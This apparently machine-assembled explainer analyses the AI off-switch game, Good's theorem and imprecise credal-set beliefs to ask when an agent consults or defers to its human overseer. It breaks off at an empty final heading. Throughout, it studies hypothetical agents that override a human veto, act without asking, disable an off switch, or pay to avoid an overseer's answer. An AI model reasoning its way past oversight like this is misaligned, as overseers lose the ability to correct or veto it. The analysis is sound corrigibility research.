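# Will an agent with imprecise beliefs ask its overseers for information?

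## Why uncertainty about an overseer's wishes is supposed to make an agent ask

In writing on AI safety, an overseer is a person whose preferences an artificial agent should serve and who can answer the agent's questions or reject its proposals. An agent that does not know exactly what its overseer wants seems to have a good reason to ask. If it acts on a guess, it may do something the overseer would hate, whereas asking first lets it go ahead only if the overseer approves. Several researchers therefore hope to keep AI systems under human control by building them to be unsure about human preferences, so that they will want people to correct them.

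The usual argument that an uncertain agent will ask its overseer is a mathematical proof that assumes an idealised agent. The agent assigns one exact probability to every relevant possibility. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible values, each weighted by its probability. When it learns something, it updates its probabilities by Bayesian conditioning on what it learned. Much of decision theory studies agents who do not fit this description, including agents with imprecise beliefs, whose evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Some of these agents turn down information they could get without giving anything up.

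### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known form of the argument. A human oversees a robot that is considering an action. The action has a value U for the human, which may be negative. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot tries to get as much value for the human as it can.

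The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, for example by disabling its off switch, and the human gets U. It can switch itself off, and the human gets 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human, who either lets it go ahead and gets U or switches it off and gets 0.

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense of letting the action proceed exactly when U is zero or more. Compared with acting at once, waiting spares the human the losses in all the cases where U is negative. Compared with switching itself off, waiting brings in the gains in all the cases where U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is its advantage over the better of the other two moves, so it equals the smaller of these two amounts:

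Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly best. This theorem holds however confident the robot is that its action is good, as long as it is not certain.

The result holds only if the human's decision carries information about U. To show this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the human with a random process, such as lightning, that shuts the robot off at a fixed rate whatever U is. Waiting is then a lottery between acting and not acting, and its expected value can't exceed that of the better option. They also point out that uncertainty about goals affects an agent's behavior only if the agent might learn more about its goal. Otherwise, the agent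 behaves exactly as it would if its distribution over goals were replaced by the average of that distribution, which is why designers had mostly ignored this uncertainty.

The robot's trust in the human matters as much as its uncertainty. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, and does worse by waiting if the human might decide badly. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, which nobody would want to equip with a big red off switch.

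Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, later illustrated the argument with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the calculation. Rob is an AI assistant that has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob instead asks Alice and lets her decide, she approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. She rejects it with probability 0.4 and gets 0. Asking her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. The formula above gives the same gain, because Alice's veto prevents losses that average 20 and occur 40% of the time.

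If Rob is more confident, the gain from consulting Alice is smaller but still positive. With values spread evenly from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and consulting her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model fits any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human, with or without an off switch. But in the game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

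### Good's theorem

The reasoning is close to an older result about information in general, which the statistician I. J. Good published in a short note in 1967. Good considered someone who can either choose now or make an observation first and choose afterwards. He showed that the second course is never worse in expectation:

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

The sum runs over the possible findings E, p(E) is the probability of each finding, and EU(f | E) is the expected utility of option f after the agent conditions on E. Each "max" selects the best available option. The left side is the value of learning and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

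The proof starts with f*, the option that is best now. This option is still available after any finding E, so the best option given E has at least as high an expected utility given E as f* does. We then multiply both sides by p(E) and add up over all findings. The left side becomes the expected utility of learning before choosing, and the right side becomes the expected utility of f* today. The two are equal if f* would still be best after every finding, in which case learning adds nothing. Otherwise learning is strictly better.

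A simpler version of the hotel case shows this. Booking is worth +10 if Alice likes the hotel and −10 if she does not, and doing nothing is worth 0. Rob thinks there is a 60% chance that she likes the hotel. If he asks her, she always answers correctly.

| | Alice says yes (0.6) | Alice says no (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option for each answer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

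Choosing now means taking the larger of the two averages in the last column, which is 2. Choosing after the answer means taking the best entry in each column and averaging those, which gives 6. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe the theorem in the same way, as the fact that an average of maximums can never be less than the maximum of the averages.

Others had seen the result before Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the theory of expected utility that the proof relies on. Skyrms also carefully states the proof's assumptions.

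The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility with a single probability function. It also assumes the agent is certain that it will condition on whatever it learns and then pick the option that is best by its new probabilities. Skyrms describes two agents who lack this certainty and so have no reason to welcome information: a prisoner who expects a captor to tamper with his brain so that he will treat every finding as its opposite, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then deliberately picks the worst option.

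Finally, the information must be free, meaning that getting it uses no resources and leaves the options and their utilities unchanged. In the film scene that Skyrms borrows, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to tell you how your novel ends, which could spoil the rest of the book. A question from Rob could also fail the condition, since being asked might change what Alice wants.

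### Asking and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to Good's. The analogy holds as long as the human never errs, but Good's theorem is about asking, while the off-switch game is about deferring. Rob *asks* if it hears Alice's answer and then chooses freely whether to book. Rob *defers* if it proposes the booking and lets Alice approve or reject it. Deferring takes options away, because Rob cannot book once Alice has said no.

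The difference appears when Alice can be wrong. Let p be Rob's probability that she likes the hotel, and let q be the reliability of her answer, meaning the probability that it matches her preference. If Rob defers, the result is +10 when she likes the hotel and says yes, which has probability pq. It is −10 when she dislikes the hotel and says yes by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and 0 otherwise. The expected value of deferring is therefore 10(p + q − 1). Wängberg and colleagues derive the general form of this calculation, for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Booking at once has an expected value of 10(2p − 1).

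If p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, booking at once is worth 8 and deferring is worth only 7, so Rob would rather not defer. Asking is still worth 8, because Rob can listen and then book regardless. Even after a no, the probability that Alice likes the hotel is about 0.69, which is high enough to make booking the better bet. So Good's theorem holds and Rob has no objection to asking, but he will book whatever Alice says. Neth bases one of his objections to the off-switch argument on the difference between welcoming answers and acting on them. An agent could always do the first and never the second, and a designer will care about both.

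### Beliefs without exact probabilities

The example so far has given Rob an exact probability, but nobody measured the range from −40 to 60. If the range were −60 to 40 instead, the average value of the booking would drop from 10 to −10.

If Alice is infallible, the choice of starting probabilities hardly matters, because consulting her beats the alternatives either way, by 18 to 10 in the original case and by 8 to 0 in the shifted one. Much of the theorem's appeal is that it seems to free designers from having to get these probabilities right. But if Alice can err, whether Rob defers depends on them, and Neth suspects that specifying the right probabilities over human preferences is about as hard as specifying the right goal.

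Making the agent as unsure as possible is not a safe choice for a designer either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of their game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the result of a correct Bayesian calculation. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but past that point it also lowered the value the robot produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

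One response is to stop claiming to have an exact probability. The classic case for this comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and you may bet on its colour for $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
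| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no exact probabilities fit both preferences. Anyone who prefers I to II because it offers a better chance of winning must think red is more likely than black. They must then also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", so they should prefer III to IV. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to stand by their choices even after seeing the conflict. He argued that they chose this way because they knew so little about the chances of black and yellow, and he called this quality of their information ambiguity.

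There is still dispute about how common the pattern is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments that found it less often than its reputation suggests. It also cites an explanation that needs no new theory of belief, which is that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. But the case for imprecise beliefs does not have to depend on how people bet. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that someone who adopts a precise number where the evidence does not support one is not giving the evidence its due.

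The standard way to represent such a state of belief is a credal set, a set of probability functions rather than just one. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. The usual rule for new evidence, full Bayesian updating, is to condition every member's probabilities on it and keep all the members. Rob's credal set might contain every probability from 0.4 to 0.7 that Alice likes the hotel. The expected utility of booking is then a range from −2 to 4 rather than a single number.

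Rob could average the committee's opinions into a single exact probability, and Good's theorem would then apply. Ellsberg accepted that people can usually form such a best estimate, but replied that they can then ask how much to trust it, and that the answer may reasonably affect what they do. A designer might also decide that imprecise beliefs aren't worth the trouble and build only agents with exact probabilities. Neth grants that this position is reasonable but sees a real drawback, since many people are wary of ambiguity and may want a machine acting for them to be wary too. This concern has some force for Rob, because it is spending Alice's money.

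### Choosing with a credal set

With exact probabilities, there is one obvious way to rank options. Each probability function in a credal set gives its own ranking, and these rankings can disagree, so the agent needs a further rule. Three such rules come up often.

Gamma-maximin, which economists call maxmin expected utility, selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. E-admissibility permits any option that maximises expected utility for at least one probability in the set. Maximality permits any option unless some other option has higher expected utility for *every* probability in the set.

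To see how they differ, we can give Rob a third option of booking only half the stay, which halves the gain or the loss but adds a surcharge of 0.5. The last three columns show expected utilities for three of the probabilities in Rob's set.

| Option | Alice likes it | Alice does not | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | −10 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Book half the stay | 4.5 | −5.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
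| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst case, 0, is the best of the three. E-admissibility permits doing nothing, which is best when p is below 0.5, and booking, which is best when p is above 0.5, but rules out the half stay, which is never best. Maximality permits all three, because no single option beats the half stay at every value of p in the range. Booking does worse than the half stay when p is 0.4, and doing nothing does worse when p is 0.7. Gamma-maximin usually settles on one option, while the other two rules often permit several without determining which to take, so an agent that follows them may be free to ask or not.

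Gamma-maximin also accounts for the choices at Ellsberg's urn, because the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I against 0 for bet II, and 2/3 for bet IV against 1/3 for bet III. But it conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle, on which you should prefer f to g now if you would prefer f on learning that E is true and also on learning that E is false. In Ellsberg's version, if you would not prefer g in either case, you should not prefer it now.

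Suppose a Gamma-maximin chooser who prefers IV to III learns, before betting, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win, so the chooser is indifferent. If it is not, IV wins only on black, whose probability is now between 0 and 2/3, while III wins only on red, whose probability is between 1/3 and 1. III has the better worst case, so the chooser prefers it. The chooser therefore prefers IV before learning whether the ball is yellow, but would not prefer it after learning either answer.

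The chooser in the example also abandons a plan. Beforehand, they prefer to end up with IV whatever the news, but on hearing "not yellow" they switch to III. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires the preferences someone has when making a plan to agree with those they have when carrying it out. The switch does obey consequentialism, which in the theory of choice over time means choosing at each point by what can still happen, ignoring past choices and outcomes that are no longer possible. Yellow is no longer possible, so its payoffs no longer count. Sticking with IV would restore consistency, but only by giving weight to a yellow ball that was not drawn. An agent that maximises expected utility and conditions on what it learns never has to choose between these requirements, because its plans and its later preferences agree automatically. Good's proof relies on that agreement when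 it values information by the choices the agent will make after receiving it.

Without that agreement, an agent may expect its later self to choose badly by its present standards, which gives it a motive to keep information from that later self. Bradley and Steele describe a case where a Gamma-maximin agent pays to avoid free evidence because either of the two possible findings would make its belief less precise (an effect called dilation). They frame the general problem as three claims that cannot all be true: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise beliefs can be rational, and that every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes permits such payments.

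If a designer gives Rob a credal set because nothing fits the evidence about Alice better, the designer needs to know which imprecise agents want to ask their overseers, and which of those act on the answer.

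## When the overseer's answer settles the matter

Whether imprecise beliefs give an agent a reason to avoid its overseer depends first on how good the overseer's answers are. In the original off-switch game, the human's decision always shows which option is better for her, though not necessarily how much better. Rob doesn't learn whether the hotel is worth 5 or 50 to Alice, but it only needs to know whether the value is positive or negative to decide whether to book.

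### An answer that is always right

U is again the value of the booking to Alice. If Rob defers and Alice never errs, she gets max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The payoffs in the simple version of the hotel case are as follows.

| | Alice likes the hotel | Alice does not |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 |

In each column, deferring does as well as the better of the other two options, and this comparison uses no probabilities. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) states an axiom called monotonicity. If one action does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the decision-maker either prefers it or is indifferent. An agent that obeys this axiom never strictly prefers booking or doing nothing over deferring, whatever its credal set.

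We can check this for Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality. For every probability function p in the credal set,

E_p[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E_p[U], 0)

This is the off-switch theorem applied separately to each probability function in the credal set. Under every one, deferring has at least as much expected utility as booking or doing nothing, so E-admissibility and maximality both permit it. Its lowest expected utility is also at least as high as that of either alternative, so Gamma-maximin permits it too. When Rob's probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected utility of deferring is between 4 and 7, that of booking is between −2 and 4, and that of doing nothing is 0.

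If every member of the credal set gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, then deferring has strictly higher expected utility than any other option under every member, so E-admissibility and maximality permit only deferring. So does Gamma-maximin, as long as the credal set contains its endpoints. But suppose Rob's probability that Alice likes the hotel ranges from 0.4 up to and including 1. At 1, booking and deferring have the same expected utility, so E-admissibility and maximality permit Rob to book without consulting her, but Gamma-maximin still requires it to defer.

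Asking does as well as deferring here. Once Alice says yes, every member of the committee agrees that booking is better, and if she says no, they all agree that it is worse. In the simple case, Rob's range shrinks to exactly 1 or 0, so its beliefs are precise by the time it has to choose.

Neth considers it well known that ambiguity aversion leads to aversion to information, and he concludes that if we build agents with imprecise beliefs, we "lose the guarantee" that they will always prefer to learn about our preferences. This is correct for learning in general, but in the off-switch game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it up, the guarantee holds because Alice's decision always identifies the better option. Neth presents imprecise beliefs and misleading answers as separate threats to the off-switch argument. But the dominance argument shows that imprecise beliefs give Rob a reason to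 refuse a free answer only if the answer might leave open which option is better.

The argument also covers another of Neth's worries, that a realistic agent can't be certain it will update its beliefs correctly. If Alice's approval or rejection takes effect automatically, the outcome doesn't depend on how Rob updates.

An agent with imprecise beliefs may also welcome less decisive evidence. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies decision-makers who see an experiment's result and then choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is Gamma-maximin stated in terms of losses. The paper proves that, for one class of imprecise beliefs, more informative experiments are more valuable to these decision-makers, as they are to a Bayesian.

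### How much a truthful answer is worth

So Rob will not refuse a truthful answer if getting it uses up nothing of value. But contacting Alice may take up her time. The most Rob would give up for the answer is the difference between what it can achieve with the answer and the best it can achieve without it.

If Rob has an exact probability p that Alice likes the hotel, choosing after hearing the answer is worth 10p. Booking at once is worth 10(2p − 1), and doing nothing is worth 0. The value of the answer is therefore the smaller of 10p and 10(1 − p). It is highest, at 5, when p is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as Rob becomes sure either way.

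If Rob follows Gamma-maximin, it will pay exactly what a Bayesian would pay whose single probability was the lowest in Rob's credal set. This is because no option does better when Alice is less likely to like the hotel, so the worst case for each option is at that lowest probability.

| Probability that Alice likes the hotel | Best worst case without the answer | Worst case with the answer | Most Rob would pay |
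|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.95 | 9 (book) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 0 (book or do nothing) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0 (do nothing) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If Rob's probability is exactly 0.95, he is already fairly sure, so the answer is worth only a little to him as insurance against a mistake. If his probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.99, he would give up ten times as much for the answer, because in the worst case booking is no better than doing nothing, while a truthful answer secures at least 5. A moderate amount of imprecision can thus make an agent more eager to consult its overseer than a confident Bayesian would be.

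When the range is 0.01 to 0.99, the effect reverses. In the worst case, Alice almost certainly dislikes the hotel and would say no, so Rob would incur the penalty for messaging her only to learn that it should do nothing. If that penalty is 0.2, the Bayesian agent and the moderately imprecise agent both message Alice, but the extremely imprecise agent neither books nor asks.

That agent looks harmless, if useless, only because doing nothing is safe in this example. Suppose the hotel has the last free room in town. If Rob does nothing, Alice gets −10 if she would have liked the hotel, because she is stranded, and 0 if she would not have, because she stays with a friend. Without an answer, the worst-case expected payoff is now −9.8 for booking and −9.9 for doing nothing, whereas with a truthful answer it is still 0.1. The same Rob that would not give up 0.2 for an answer before would now give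 up as much as 9.9, or about 3.4 if it could hedge by tossing a weighted coin. So to predict whether a Gamma-maximin agent will ask, a designer needs to know whether it has a safe default as well as how wide its credal set is.

E-admissibility doesn't give a definite price. In the original example, with either of the two ranges in the table, it requires Rob to consult Alice if the cost is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 5, it permits him either to consult her or to book without asking, because the answer isn't worth its cost by the probabilities of the member at 0.99.

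Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study how penalties on messages affect deference in their own version of the off-switch game, which uses a single probability distribution. A robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers if messages carry a penalty, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot defers to a rational human when the expected gain covers the penalty. They advise a human who wants to keep the off switch not to penalise messages. That advice matters even more for an agent with a very wide credal set and a safe default, since even a tiny penalty stops it from asking.

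### When the answer can be wrong

The dominance argument fails if Alice can say yes to a hotel she would hate or no to one she would love. Deferring then does worse than booking in some states and worse than doing nothing in others, so the choice depends on the agent's probabilities. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives two conditions for the off-switch result: the agent's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and it must treat the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of its true objective.

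Neth shows how little error it takes. He returns to the case where the value of the booking is spread evenly from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel and booking outright is worth 40. If she likes it, it is worth 45 to her on average, and if she doesn't, it is worth −5. Now let her answer be wrong with probability e, whichever she prefers. The expected value of deferring is

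0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

When e exceeds about 1.2%, this drops below 40, and Rob does better by its own assessment if it books without consulting her.

The threshold is so low because a mistaken veto loses Alice 45 on average, a correct one spares her a loss of only 5, and Rob thinks she is nine times as likely to like the hotel as not. In the simple version, where the gain and the loss are both 10, deferring beats booking whenever Alice's reliability q is higher than Rob's confidence p, so a Rob that is 90% confident would defer if her error rate were below 10%. Neth points out that in either version, any error rate above zero can stop Rob from deferring if Rob is confident enough.

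Asking, by contrast, never makes a Bayesian worse off. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, slightly less than booking. If Rob asks and Alice says no, his probability that she likes the hotel falls from 0.9 to about 0.16. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. So Rob books whatever she says, and asking is worth exactly 40, the same as booking without asking.

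When the error rate is below 1.2%, asking and deferring are worth the same, because Rob would obey a no even if it were free to ignore it. Above 1.2%, obeying a no does more harm than good, so Rob would override it if it could. Deferring is then worth less than asking, because only deferring requires Rob to obey.

Neth gives several reasons to expect errors in Alice's reply. A noisy channel might garble it, which could perhaps be fixed, but she might also be lying or deceiving herself, or have strategic reasons to mislead. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human has no incentive to deceive a robot that shares her payoff, so strategic lies would need a motive from outside their game, but the other sources of error remain. A designer might try to hard-wire Rob to believe that Alice is never wrong. Neth doubts that this would work, because an advanced agent needs an accurate picture of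 human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Imprecise beliefs change how reliable Alice must be before Rob defers to her. If Rob knows her reliability q and follows Gamma-maximin, the worst case is again the lowest probability in his range, a. In the simple version, deferring is best when q is at least as large as both a and 1 − a. With an exact probability of 0.95, Rob defers only if Alice is right at least 95% of the time. With a range from 0.5 to 0.99, he defers to anyone who does better than a coin toss. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, she has to be right at least 99% of the time, and otherwise he does nothing. These figures apply to deferring when Rob knows Alice's reliability. Asking her, or not knowing how reliable she is, raises a further difficulty.

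One reply to Neth is that an agent should not always defer to a mistaken human, and that Rob behaves correctly when it ignores a wrong answer. As *The Veto Variable* summarises, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell made the related point that when a human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions.

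Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is fine if its starting probabilities are reasonable, but says it can look terrible if they are strange. This brings back the problem of choosing the right starting probabilities. He imagines Rob considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is confident that people would approve on balance and suspects that their answers might mislead it, so it goes ahead without asking. A single such failure could be irreversible, and Neth sees no good reason to think these failures would be very rare.

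The reply is right that unconditional obedience is a poor goal for an agent that understands its overseer well. But it doesn't fit Neth's own example very well. At an error rate of 2%, Rob overrides a veto that it thinks is about 84% likely to be correct. It books anyway because it thinks the stakes favour booking, and its estimate of the stakes comes from the same unchecked starting probabilities. Overseers want a veto mainly for cases where the agent's probabilities are wrong, but the agent uses those same probabilities to decide whether to obey it.

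An agent's private information can have a similar effect even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a file-deletion example in which an assistant that always waits for approval earns 1 on average. Under the best joint policy, the assistant sometimes runs code without asking and earns 1.75 on average.

### When the overseer can't compare the options

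Alice might also answer, carefully and honestly, that she can't choose, which would leave the matter unsettled. Benavoli and colleagues also consider this possibility. In their game, the human first sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses the record to learn a probability distribution over her utility, then decides whether to replace the status quo with a new option, do nothing, or defer. They call the human rational if her choices always follow her utility, and bounded-rational if she has trouble telling close options apart. They also criticise the earlier analysis by Wängberg and colleagues as unrealistic for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility.

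Their results for deferring depend on the kind of human and on whether the robot is uncertain about her utility.

| Human | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, one utility | never dominated | always optimal |
| Makes random errors, one utility | never optimal | depends on the numbers |
| Can't separate close options and says so | dominated if the options are close, otherwise not | depends on the numbers and the criterion |
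| Rational, several competing utilities | never dominated | never dominated |
| Makes random errors, several utilities | always dominated | depends on the case |

For a rational human with one utility, the proof is the same dominance argument with the status quo in place of 0. Benavoli and colleagues use a single distribution, but the argument also holds for a credal set because it compares payoffs state by state.

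As in the original game, a robot that is certain of the human's utility has no reason to defer to her if she makes mistakes. The three researchers conclude that designers should not build robots on models that give a single best estimate and no measure of uncertainty.

In the third row of the table, the two options are so close that the human can't tell them apart, so she selects both. The payoff from deferring is then a pair of numbers, the utility of the new option and that of the status quo, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. The expected value of deferring is also a pair, so the designer must also choose how the robot compares it with the single numbers for going ahead and doing nothing. Under criterion A, deferring is optimal if the *lower* number in the pair is at least as high as both alternatives, while criterion B requires this only of the *higher* number.

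For example, suppose Rob thinks there is an 80% chance that the booking is worth 2 to Alice, a 10% chance that it is worth 10, and a 10% chance that it is worth −10. Booking at once is worth 1.6. Alice can't detect differences smaller than 3, and the penalty for indecision is 0.5. If Rob defers, she recognises the very good case and the very bad one, but in the middle case she gets either 1.5 or −0.5. Deferring is therefore worth either 2.2 or 0.6. It is optimal under criterion B because 2.2 is more than 1.6, but not under criterion A, because 0.6 is less.

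Benavoli and colleagues link criterion A to maximality and criterion B to E-admissibility. The link to maximality is loose, since maximality requires only that no other option be better on both numbers, and deferring meets this condition in the example. Criterion A is stricter, because it requires deferring to be no worse than the alternatives on either number. Criterion B is easier to meet, but it doesn't require Rob to consult Alice. It also permits booking, because booking is better on the lower number.

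Alice may also find options incomparable because she cares about several things that conflict. She might want both comfort and a low price, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, assume that such a human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better overall. They again conclude that deferring to her is never dominated if she is rational. This is weaker than saying that deferring is always optimal, and they note that the robot may be left undecided between actions it can't compare.

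Even the weaker result can fail if Rob averages over states. It holds in any single state, because Alice turns down the booking only when it isn't better for her on every count. But suppose Rob thinks it equally likely that the booking would gain Alice 10 in comfort and lose her 1 in money, or lose her 1 in comfort and gain her 10 in money. She can't rank the booking against the status quo in either case, so she turns it down both times and gets 0 on both counts. Booking without consulting her gives an average of 4.5 on both, so a Rob that compares averages would prefer to do that, even though Alice is rational and honest.

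In the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues warn against forcing an overseer to choose. If Alice has to say yes or no when she is torn, she may weigh comfort against price differently from one day to the next and reverse herself. To the robot, she then seems to make random errors, and a robot with no uncertainty will never defer to someone who does. The researchers point out that developers usually collect preference data for aligning language models by forcing people to pick one of two answers. They recommend letting people say that they can't compare the options, which restores the result that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, subject to the problem with averages.

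## How an ambiguous answer can make asking look harmful

Suppose now that Rob has a precise belief about Alice's taste but a very imprecise one about how reliable her reply would be. Rob puts the probability that she likes the hotel at 0.6, so booking is worth 2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Rob has never asked her anything before. She may read her messages carefully, or she may answer in a hurry and confirm what she meant to cancel. Rob assumes only that q, the reliability of her reply, is between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same whether or not she likes the hotel.

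Asking costs nothing, and Rob could still decide afterwards whether to book. But if it follows Gamma-maximin and full Bayesian updating, Rob would pay to avoid hearing her answer.

### What the reply does to Rob's belief

A yes can come about in two ways. Either Alice likes the hotel and her reply is right, which has probability 0.6q, or she dislikes it and her reply is wrong, which has probability 0.4(1 − q). So

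Pr(likes | yes) = 0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4(1 − q))

Full Bayesian updating does this calculation for every q in the range. At q = 0.1 the result is 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14, and at q = 0.9 it is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. If Alice says no instead, q and 1 − q swap places in the formula. The highest trust in her, q = 0.9, then gives 0.14 and the lowest, q = 0.1, gives 0.93, so the range is the same whichever answer she gives.

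Rob's belief therefore widens from exactly 0.6 to the range from 0.14 to 0.93, whichever answer it gets. This widening is called dilation. Formally, an experiment dilates an event if, for every possible result, the old range of probabilities for the event lies strictly inside the new one.

After either answer, the expected value of booking ranges from about −7.1 to 8.6. Under gamma-maximin, Rob judges booking by the lowest value, −7.1, and does nothing. If Rob can foresee this, it knows that asking will lead to no booking, worth 0, instead of a booking worth 2. It would therefore give up as much as 2 in expected value to avoid the answer.

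No single member of the committee would pay to avoid hearing Alice's answer. A member who is sure that q is 0.9 would book if Alice said yes and not if she said no, which is worth 5. A member who is sure that q is 0.1 would do the reverse, which is also worth 5. Each of them would pay 3 to hear from Alice. They disagree only about what her answer would mean, but that is enough to make the committee pay to avoid it.

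Good's theorem implies that an agent with an exact value for q never loses by asking. Once Alice answers, the agent can follow whichever of three policies is best. Booking whatever she says is worth 2, booking only if she says yes is worth 10q − 4 (the same as deferring), and booking only if she says no is worth 6 − 10q. Asking is also safe if the agent doesn't know q but spreads its probability over many values, because only their average matters for a single reply. A Bayesian who thinks every value from 0.1 to 0.9 is equally likely has an average of 0.5, so it treats Alice's answer as a coin toss, ignores it, and books.

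After hearing the answer, Rob could still book, but booking no longer looks best. Its probability is now a range instead of 0.6, and it will act on that range rather than ignore the answer, unless it can hold itself to a plan made earlier.

### How reliable Alice has to be

Rob's reluctance to ask depends on how low her reliability might be. Booking only if she says yes is worth more than 2 when q is above 0.6. The table shows what happens as the bottom of the range rises.

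| Range for q | Belief after yes | Belief after no | Rob then books | Worst-case value of asking | Rob would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.14 to 0.93 | 0.14 to 0.93 | never | 0 | 2 to avoid it |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | 0.55 to 0.93 | 0.14 to 0.65 | only on a yes | 0.5 | 1.5 to avoid it |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | 0.65 to 0.93 | 0.14 to 0.55 | only on a yes | 1.5 | 0.5 to avoid it |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 0.14 to 0.39 | only on a yes | 3 | 1 to get it |

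With a range of 0.7 to 0.9, Rob is keen to ask. As long as the top of the range is above 0.6, it wants to ask only if the bottom is above 0.6 as well. (If the whole range lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the answer changes nothing. If the whole range lies below 0.4, Rob wants to hear from Alice so that it can do the opposite.)

The threshold of 0.6 is Rob's confidence that Alice likes the hotel, so it changes with that confidence. A Bayesian Rob applies this threshold when deciding whether to defer to Alice, but not when deciding whether to ask her. A Gamma-maximin agent applies it to both decisions if its opinion of Alice's reliability is vague enough.

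The third row of the table shows no dilation in the strict sense. The old probability of 0.6 lies outside both new ranges, because every member now rates Alice as better than a coin toss. Rob still pays to avoid asking her, because the member that sets the worst case changes once she answers. After a no, Rob refuses to book because of the member at 0.9, which treats the no as strong evidence. Before asking, the worst case comes from the member at 0.55, which treats a no from Alice as too weak a signal to justify cancelling a booking. So in this example, making sure that the agent thinks its overseer is better than chance rules out dilation but not the refusal to ask.

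The problem arises only if Rob would otherwise book. Suppose Rob's probability that Alice likes the hotel is 0.4, or ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. Without asking, it would do nothing. Asking has no expected loss under any probability in its set, because Rob will book after hearing the answer only if booking then has an expected gain under all of them. That is somewhat reassuring if doing nothing is safe. But it also means that the agent in this example avoids asking its overseer only when it would otherwise act on its own, which is when an overseer would most want to hear from it.

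### When dilation occurs

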